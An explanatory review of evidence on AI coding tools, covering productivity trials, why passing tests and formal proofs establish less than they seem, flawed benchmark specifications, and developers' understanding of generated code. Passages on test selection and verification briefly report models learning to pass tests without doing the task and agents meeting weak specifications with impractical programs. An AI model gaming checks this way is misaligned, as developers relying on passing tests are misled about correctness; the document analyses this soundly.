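For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten, which counts as a tenfold gain in speed. But if the researcher would never have bothered to build it by hand, AI has added a dashboard that may not matter much to the project instead of saving nine hours of work.

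The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in value at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Both figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

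### Extending code that others wrote with AI

Most of these studies end when the first developer finishes. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI takes more work for the next developer to extend. Their experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

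In the first phase, developers who used AI finished about 31% faster at the median. The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. If both results hold in general, AI saves the first developer time without slowing the second or lowering the quality of their code.

Developers with AI worked faster in the first phase, but the comparison wasn't fair because the researchers deliberately gave AI to people who already liked using it. A larger share of the developers without AI were advanced Java programmers, which may have reduced the measured benefit.

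The second phase did assign code at random, but it was too small to rule out a moderate negative effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 participants for it and got 75, which gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. It had a more than 40% chance of missing a difference of half a standard deviation. About half of all participants also worked with interruptions, so many completion times are estimates from memory.

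Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so nobody had to extend code with obvious faults. Each person also made just one further change. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiments with agents, described earlier, structural problems built up over a series of requests, so a single extension might not reveal them.

Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common, when developers still wrote or closely directed much of the code. Their result is reassuring about code that a professional wrote with an assistant's help, but not about a large change that an agent wrote alone and a developer barely read.

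### Field studies of coding agents

The largest randomised trials with published results tested autocomplete. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to an assistant that suggested code raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. But the experiments took place in 2022 and 2023 with a version of GitHub Copilot based on GPT-3.5, according to InfoQ (2024), so they provide little evidence about agents.

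Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, when the company offered them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They estimate that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and that the increase lasted all four months. Because these engineers already had Copilot in their editors, the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to older AI tools.

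The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and those who had been merging more code were more likely to try Copilot CLI. Researchers can adjust for past activity, but they can't easily account for an engineer who starts using an agent just as a busy project begins. Microsoft also sells Copilot. The result doesn't contradict Hua's, because having an agent could make a large difference even if replacing it with a slightly better one does not.

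Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and measured their output at several stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work independently, as a multiple of what it would have been without any of these tools.

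| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only about 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into turning it into finished software, both starting at 1 and given equal weight:

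output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

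The same tools can look revolutionary or only moderately helpful depending on the measure used. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI assistants and productivity and counted 187 different measures, of which a typical study used about five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

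Randomised trials could separate the effects of agents from differences in who chooses to use them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in which 54 students built a web game. Students with an agent running GPT-4.1 worked faster and more accurately than those whose chatbot gave only short snippets, but they understood their code less well.

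A far larger trial took place in August 2026 at an IT services company in India. Bennett and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a registry entry that doesn't yet list results. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees, including some who don't write code in their jobs, and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group had no AI, another had GitHub Copilot with the small Claude Haiku model, and a third also had the larger Claude Sonnet and Opus. Employees without coding skills always received AI.

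Each participant had seven hours to add features to an internal application, and hidden tests determined the score. Participants received a precise specification for half the tasks, and for the other half they had to work out the same kind of requirements from the transcript of an interview with a non-technical colleague. The trial can measure whether AI helps less when developers must first work out what a request means. The researchers also had the models attempt every task alone, to measure how much the participants added.

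This trial will measure how much people complete in a day, but not how easily anyone can maintain the result. Bennett and colleagues also removed every task that the strongest model had solved on its first attempt when given a pasted specification, so the trial leaves out some of the work where an agent would probably save the most time.

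## What passing tests and formal proofs can establish

Most of the studies described so far count a program as correct if it passes its tests, but many of them found incorrect programs that passed. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The usual reason is that there are too many possible inputs to try them all, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues explain in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025).

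There are exceptions. If bookings start and end on the hour, from 0 to 23, there are only 331,776 possible lists of two bookings, and a computer could try them all in under a second. But there are about 63 trillion lists of five, which would take two years at a million tests per second. In practice, people infer that a program is correct from a small number of passed tests. That inference relies on four assumptions:

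1. The program does as well on inputs that nobody tested as on the tested ones.
2. The expected results in the tests are right.
3. Nobody selected or adjusted the program to pass these particular tests.
4. Whoever wrote the tests did not make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the program.

### What random tests support

The first assumption is easiest to examine if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. Suppose the program gives wrong answers on a share f of those inputs, and the tester correctly checks its answers on n of them. It passes every test with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes eight random tests with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. HumanEval has about eight tests per task, so even if they were random, they would rarely distinguish such a program from a perfect one.

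We can also work backwards from a run of passes. The failure rate at which n passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Random tests passed, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A program with a failure rate above the limit would have failed at least one of the tests more than 95% of the time. The probability that this program is below the limit also depends on how reliable such programs usually are, so it is not necessarily 95%.

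A failure rate of 1% might be fine for a script someone runs twice, but a system that processes 10,000 lists a day would get about 100 of them wrong. Showing that the system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million random tests, all of them passing, and no number of passes would show that the failure rate is zero.

### Why benchmark tests are not random samples

The failure rate depends on both the code and how people use the program. The original bookings function could pass a million tests using only lists from a database that sorts them, and the tester would still learn nothing about how it handles unsorted lists.

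Benchmark authors rarely sample test inputs from real use. They write small inputs by hand, or reuse tests that developers wrote for one fix. Tests chosen this way can be much better at finding errors than random ones. If only one list in a hundred is out of order, a tester needs 69 random lists for an even chance of including one, but a tester who thinks of that case needs only one test. This is why about 14 well-chosen tests per task could expose nearly as many of GPT-4's errors as the full EvalPlus set.

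Chosen tests can also be much worse than random ones. Someone who never thinks of unsorted lists can write hundreds of tests without including any. The formula above doesn't apply to hand-picked tests, so passing 300 of them doesn't put a 1% limit on the failure rate. For security, even a perfect sample of ordinary use would be misleading, because attackers search for the rare inputs that make the code fail.

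### The oracle problem

A computer can easily generate a million random lists of bookings, but the tester also needs to know the right answer for each. Barr and colleagues call this the oracle problem, and note that four decades of research on generating inputs did not solve it. They sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how a program's output is judged. In 317, it is judged using a specification, and in 245 using some other source, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 rely on obvious signs of failure, such as a crash. The remaining 56 cover how to test without an automatic oracle.

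Passing tests are less informative when the oracle is weak. If the tester checks only for crashes, and one wrong answer in ten causes a crash, then 300 random passes put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% they would give if the tester detected every wrong answer.

Sometimes a tester can find an error without knowing the right answer. Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. Reordering a list of bookings, for example, shouldn't change the merged result. The agent's function gives different answers when the same two bookings are reordered, so at least one answer is wrong. A computer could repeat this check on millions of lists. But a function that always returned an empty list would pass every time, so the tester needs other checks too.

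### How selection changes the meaning of a pass

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate programs for a task and 100 of them are right. All the right ones pass the tests, but so do 5% of the wrong ones, which is 45 programs. Of the 145 that pass, 69% are right. On a harder task, only 10 of the 1,000 might be right. If 5% of the wrong ones still passed, about 50 wrong programs would pass along with those 10, so only 17% of the passing programs would be right.

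In general, if a share p of the candidates are right, and the tests reject a share r of the right ones and accept a share a of the wrong ones, then

share of passing programs that are right = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

Only a third of GPT-Neo's passing solutions to the two-test APPS problems were right, even though the tests rejected nearly all its wrong solutions. The model solved so few of these problems that the small share of wrong solutions that passed still outnumbered the correct ones.

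A pass is therefore more trustworthy when the model usually succeeds at that kind of task. If 90% of candidate programs are correct, 99% of those that pass the tests above are correct. If only 1% are correct, then for 95% of passing programs to be correct, the tests could accept no more than about one in 1,900 incorrect programs. Developers need the strongest tests for the tasks that models find hardest.

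Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong program will pass the tests. If a model can't do a task, but each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 99.4%. In that case, a developer who keeps the first passing version will almost certainly end up with a wrong program. This may partly explain why the EvalPlus tests lowered pass@100 more than pass@1.

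An agent that edits its code until the tests pass also selects for passing code, but more efficiently. More generally, models optimised against tests can learn to pass them without doing the task.

It helps to hold back some tests until the end, as CodeAssay does with half of its tests. But if a developer looks at the held-back results and asks the agent to try again, those tests also influence which code is selected.

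### When a model tests its own code

Agents often write tests for their own code, and the same misunderstanding can end up in both. *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes a generated function that checked whether a credit card had expired. A card is valid until the end of the month printed on it, but the function compared today's date with the first day of that month, so a card marked September 2026 was treated as expired from 2 September. One of the generated tests checked that this card had expired by 16 September. The test passed, although the card should have been valid for two more weeks.

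Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and a harder benchmark. For each task, they kept at most one solution that gave wrong answers but failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests. Then they had the models write tests. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution.

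A model caught about 14% of the faults when it wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. All five models did better without the code. Asking them to summarise the code first, reason step by step or double-check their tests did not eliminate the difference. Even deliberately vague descriptions of the MBPP tasks led to better tests than the full description and the code together.

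The number of tests and the share of lines they ran did not explain the difference. Tests written from the description alone caught the fault more often than the others, even though they often triggered it less. The most likely explanation is that the models that saw the code chose inputs that exposed the fault, then wrote down the wrong answer as the expected one. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected answers directly. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also reports that models often write tests that treat the errors in buggy code as correct behavior.

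The five models are mostly small or cheap, and the experiment deliberately favoured faults that are hard to catch, so stronger models may do better on ordinary code. Developers can easily apply the findings by having the model write tests before it writes the code, or in a separate conversation that doesn't include the code. However, even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults.

Having a different author write the tests should help, but probably less than it would if the two authors' mistakes were independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test inputs, different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance. If two programs are each wrong on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both are wrong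 on 0.01% of inputs. If half of each program's failures fall on the same difficult inputs, both are wrong on at least 0.5%, 50 times as many. Two language models trained on much of the same public code may well share even more mistakes than two students do.

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Bhati proposes combining different kinds of evidence for risky changes, such as static analysis, tests written by people and a trial release. More tests alone may add little. Bhati cites a study in which agents wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on those they solved, and used many of the tests to observe what the code did rather than to check it.

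### Formal verification and the forgotten elements

Formal verification uses a proof that covers all inputs instead of testing a sample of them. According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a verified program consists of the code, a formal specification, and a proof that the code meets the specification. A unit test might check that f(3) equals 5, while the specification describes the right behaviour for every valid input.

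*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that removes the element at position k from a list. The precondition, a requirement on the inputs, is that k is a position in the list. The postcondition, a requirement on the result, is that the list is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and those after it have moved one position toward the start.

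A program called a proof checker confirms each step of a formal proof. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver finds most of the proof, and the programmer supplies hints. In Lean, the programmer or a model writes the steps.

If the proof checker is sound, a program with a valid proof meets its specification on every input. Choosing a program that passes from many attempts is therefore much less risky than it is with tests, because even a thousand attempts don't make a proven program more likely to violate its specification. But the specification can be wrong, and many attempts may produce a program that satisfies a flawed one.

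Sorting is a standard example. Suppose the specification for sorting a list of numbers requires only that each number in the result be no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification should also require the result to contain the same elements as the input.

A specification for sorting has to require that the result be in order and contain each number exactly as many times as the input does. If it requires only an ordered result of the same length, a program could overwrite the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on, as the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* shows. If it requires an ordered result containing every number in the input and no others, a program could still drop duplicates. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for a verification language, deliberately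 leaves in this weakness as an exercise.

A proof can miss a requirement that the request left out, as the bookings function shows. A plausible specification has a precondition that every booking ends after it starts, and a postcondition that the result covers exactly the same hours as the input, without overlaps. The agent's original function violates the postcondition on unsorted lists, so it could not be proved correct. Adding the sort would make a proof possible, but the code would still not reject backwards bookings, because the precondition means it doesn't have to handle them.

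The specification also does not define how to handle bookings that only touch, so a function could split a booking from 1 to 5 into four one-hour bookings and still have a valid proof.

### Recent results on verified code

Models have become much better at writing proofs. In May 2025, the best general-purpose model on VERINA's 189 small Lean tasks, OpenAI's o3, wrote code that passed the tests for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%. With one attempt per task, it completed only 4.9% of the proofs. In *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 received the formal specifications of the same tasks and produced both a program and an accepted proof for 68.8%, or 74.6% with a method for planning the program and proof together. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because Opus could use Lean's tools and repair its work.

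In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested models on a much larger collection of 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. The three sets of tasks differ, so the gaps don't measure the difficulty of the languages alone. The researchers inspected a sample of the specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) used only 423 of the Lean tasks and left out the other sources because of their specifications.

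An audit of another benchmark, CLEVER, suggests that writing the specification may now be the harder part. CLEVER turns 161 HumanEval problems into Lean tasks. The model writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference, then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no model completed all four steps on more than one task.

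In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on CLEVER. The agents fully completed up to 59 tasks, but an audit found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Where the specifications were sound, agents completed up to 96.2% of the tasks. In 13 other tasks, the benchmark rejected an agent's specification that was a reasonable reading of the description because it differed from the reference. Tests can make a similar error by rejecting a correct patch because it uses a different function name.

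Half of CLEVER's specifications had errors, while Liu and colleagues found defective reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval problems. The two audits used different standards, but formal specifications are evidently hard to write even for very short programs.

Verifying whole projects is harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 real repositories into Lean and gave agents 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The strongest agent fully solved 27 of the 43 projects but proved nothing in the hardest ones. Agents could sometimes avoid a difficult proof by writing a simpler program that met the same specifications. But on the harder projects, their rewrites broke proofs elsewhere.

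Vero also lets agents challenge the benchmark by proving that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violates it. These challenges revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They work less well for specifications that are too weak, because a program can easily satisfy them. For example, a challenge would not expose the faulty sorting specification.

Even a sound specification may leave out something the user cares about. *P³* notes that agents sometimes met the specifications in VERINA and AlgoVeri with impractical programs, including some whose run time grows exponentially with input size. The benchmarks did not limit run time.

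### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on proof as a social process

Long before models could write such proofs, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification would not increase anyone's confidence in software. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read the proof, explain it to one another, use the result and correct mistakes, and that nobody would do this for a proof about a program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification that nobody will ever read.

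They were also wrong to think it impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real work. Ye and colleagues point to verified operating system kernels, cryptographic protocols and distributed systems. The objection that nobody reads the proofs is also much weaker now, because a proof checker can check them. A message to a system safety mailing list, *Fetzer*, agrees that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but doesn't treat this as much of a problem.

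Other parts of the paper apply rather well to generated code. De Millo and colleagues point out that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other, and no proof can cover that step. CLEVER's 80 faulty specifications are errors in this step. People found them through something like the social process the paper describes, except that AI agents did much of the reading.

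De Millo and colleagues also argue that a proof has value only if the specification and the program were "independently derived". When developers change one to fit the other, they no longer have two separate criteria to compare. An agent that writes a specification after its own code could make the same mistake in both, as in the credit card example, and the proof would still succeed.

Their last warning is about overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the Titanic. In the bookings example, a developer who sees that the merging function is verified might remove the booking form's check for backwards times. But the proof assumes that no such bookings reach the function, so without the check it might no longer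 apply.

The paper divided its readers. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the journal in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for explaining why not to seek formal proofs of programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport criticized the paper in a reply also titled *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later said that the paper had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions, and had presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and the unrealistic hopes of verification's most naive supporters. Forty years later, someone still objected to including the paper in a collection of classics, according to Lipton in *a polemical overreach* (2019).

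### Fetzer's objection and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but only experience can show what a running program will do, because it is part of a physical system. He concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

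Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed that a proof guarantees what the hardware will do, and many papers carefully stated the limits of proofs. They also pointed to work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. One of the ten was Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with Knight had shown the limits of another way to make software reliable.

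Fetzer answered that such work could not avoid the problem. A proof about an abstract model of a processor is conclusive, but only observation can show whether a real processor behaves like the model. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, arguing instead that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that program verification is impossible. A specification that is logically equivalent to "true" demands nothing, so every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim in its most general form, but only because the specification is empty. The example does not help someone who wants to know whether a machine will return the right bookings.

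Proofs and tests can each find errors that the other misses. A proof covers every input but depends on assumptions about the compiler and the machine. Testing avoids those assumptions by running the real program on a real machine, but only on a few inputs. For some of their Lean tasks, Bursuc and colleagues hide unit tests from the model and run them after it has produced a verified program. If the task were to sort a list and the specification forgot to require the same elements, a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification but fail a test with the input [3, 1, 2].

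## What developers know about code they did not write

Tests and proofs mainly help developers know that code works, which is different from knowing why it is the way it is or being accountable for it. A developer who merges the bookings function after its tests pass has some reason to believe it works, but may have no answer if a colleague asks why it keeps a booking from 1 to 3 separate from one from 3 to 5. And if two groups turn up for the same room next month, the office staff will expect somebody to explain what happened and fix it.

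### Naur's theory building

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur called this knowledge a theory, in a sense that comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can

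- explain how each part relates to whatever the program helps people do
- explain why each part is the way it is
- see how best to change the program when somebody needs something new.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it slightly and run it on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, long design documents and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major proposals, group B ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. Group A spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made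 it useless.

Naur didn't think better documents would have solved the problem. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles things the program already does, and he held that no set of rules can capture such resemblances. Similarly, someone who knows Newton's laws but can't recognise that they apply to both pendulums and planets does not have Newton's theory. A programmer can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some fit the program's theory and others are patches that slowly ruin it, but all of them would pass a test that checks only behaviour.

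In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory is in charge of it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when somebody wants a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considered it strictly impossible to recover the theory from documentation alone, and thought a new team should usually discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

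The evidence for all this is a few anecdotes, and group B did produce the compiler it wanted.

### What Naur's argument predicts for generated code

A program that an agent wrote from a short request, and that nobody has studied, is dead from the start by Naur's definition. It may still work perfectly, but his argument implies that there will be trouble when somebody changes it.

Suppose the office wants ten minutes for cleaning after every booking. A developer who knows that the function keeps back-to-back bookings separate because each has its own host will put the cleaning time between them. One who doesn't know this might add ten minutes to each booking's end time before calling the function. The booking from 1 to 3 then ends at 3:10, so it overlaps the one that starts at 3, and the function merges two meetings with different hosts. The function's tests still pass because nobody has changed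 the function.

SlopCodeBench comes close to testing the prediction, because its agents had to extend code without the conversation that produced it. The code usually became more tangled, but so did about half of the human projects. Many of those projects presumably still had their original developers, so the result isn't strong support for Naur.

A model might also be able to hold a theory itself. Naur tied theories to human beings because rules can't capture the resemblances involved. But a language model doesn't work from rules that somebody wrote down, so this argument doesn't clearly exclude it. Agents also fix real bugs in projects they know only from the text, which makes "strictly impossible" look too strong, at least if a good fix requires some of the theory. However, an agent with no memory of earlier sessions has to work out the theory again in each new one.

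Naur's advice to start afresh is much easier to follow now that an agent can rewrite a small program in minutes. But if nobody studies the new version, developers will understand it no better than the old one.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Programmers have spoken of "technical debt" since 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to borrowing money. The team saves time now but works more slowly later. Several recent papers apply the metaphor to developers' understanding of code, but they don't agree on the terms.

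*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system and "intent debt" for the loss of the reasons behind the design. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses "comprehension debt" for the understanding that developers knowingly put off when they accept code before they can explain it or change it safely. One participant asks the AI to fix each bug, then runs regression tests to check that old features still work. The study describes this as bypassing the debt instead of repaying it.

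*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. By this definition, a script that somebody runs once and deletes creates almost no debt, however little anyone understands it. If agents could reliably do all future maintenance, the debt would shrink without anybody learning anything. The participant who hands every bug back to the AI is in effect assuming that agents will be able to do this.

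Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed practitioners' non-academic writing about the problem. They conclude that the debt can go unnoticed while the code works, the tests pass and the features ship. Code reviews reveal it only if reviewers ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as its behaviour. Their sources are practitioners' opinions, which don't show how much anyone understands.

### Confidence in code and answers that are wrong

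Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, compared how secure people believed their code was with how secure it actually was. They gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe that it was secure. Perry and colleagues report that participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts had fewer vulnerabilities in their code. The study didn't assign levels of trust, so these participants may have already known more about security.

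The assistant was codex-davinci-002, a long-obsolete OpenAI model, and results were mixed even then. In another experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, people writing C with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs than people without one. Newer models write secure code more often, although the tests described earlier still found many working programs with security holes. People using a better model aren't necessarily better at identifying those programs.

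Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. In a study with 12 programmers, the participants overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, often because it was thorough and well written.

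Together, these figures suggest that about one answer in five contained an error that a reader would miss (0.52 × 0.39 = 0.20). The 52% error rate is out of date, because the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than current models. If a current model is wrong 5% of the time and readers still miss 39% of those errors, they would miss an error in about one answer in 50. They might become less alert as errors become rarer.

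In two of the experiments below, people who understood their code less well also tended to say so. The developers in METR's first trial, by contrast, were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

### Experiments on understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much people learn about a new library when AI helps them use it. Their 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half had access to a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

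The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them on their own. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts.

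Results within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
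| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last groups both had the assistant write the code, but the last group spent a few extra minutes asking about it. That group had only two people, and participants chose how to work, so this is only a promising idea. The instructions also told participants to work as fast as possible, which probably discouraged questions. A stronger model than GPT-4o, which is now old, wouldn't obviously help people learn more, since GPT-4o could already do both tasks.

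Balepur and colleagues tested how well students knew their own programs. The students built a web game with either an agent or a more limited chatbot, then answered 12 questions about the code they had just submitted, mostly without being shown it. The agent group scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better, although its games had worked better to begin with. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The students still preferred the agent, and one in the chatbot group asked what the point of learning all this was "when the AI can build it out for you".

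*Echoes of AI* found that code written with an assistant took no longer to extend, which seems to conflict with this, but the experiment addressed a different question. It tested whether AI makes code harder for strangers to work with, while Naur's concern is what happens when only strangers are left to work on it. New developers did all the extending in the experiment, so nobody in either group had the original author's theory.

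Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) made the most direct comparison in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each of their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in the two methods and in a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

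| Code | Planted faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants understood code they had written with AI much better than a stranger's code, though not quite as well as code they had written without AI. The assistant saved them about ten minutes of programming on average, but they spent about 30 seconds longer searching for faults. They also missed 20% of the faults in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in the code they had written without AI. Participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated code took longer to find each fault.

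The methods were very short and participants searched them for faults soon after writing them, so part of the difference was memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own methods and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted ones. The gap could be much larger for a program of many files, or after six months, but people also forget their own code. However, Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

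### How much developers check

In their screen recordings, Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference in how people tested the two kinds of code, so participants did not seem to make up for their weaker understanding of generated code by checking it more carefully. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one summarised the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

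Some real sessions involve more scrutiny. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the users' commits. Users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44% of turns. But in 41% of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all the code that the user committed.

*Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, November 2026) reports on a study that found verification "has not kept pace" with the shift to AI-generated code. What teams check before shipping this code matters more than how many teams ship it, because shipping it isn't careless in itself.

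### The case for relying on unread code

Developers rely every day on compilers and libraries they have never read. Storey acknowledges that people have long worked on systems no single person understands. It isn't obvious why generated code should have to meet a higher standard.

One reason is that users of a popular library can rely on what other people know. Its maintainers can explain the design, and thousands of users find and report its faults. A function that an agent wrote this morning has one user and perhaps nobody who can explain it. Still, plenty of useful old software has outlived its authors, so people already depend on programs that Naur would call dead. Depending on them is usually sensible when the code is stable and has a long history of use, but it is harder to defend for new code that somebody will have to change next month.

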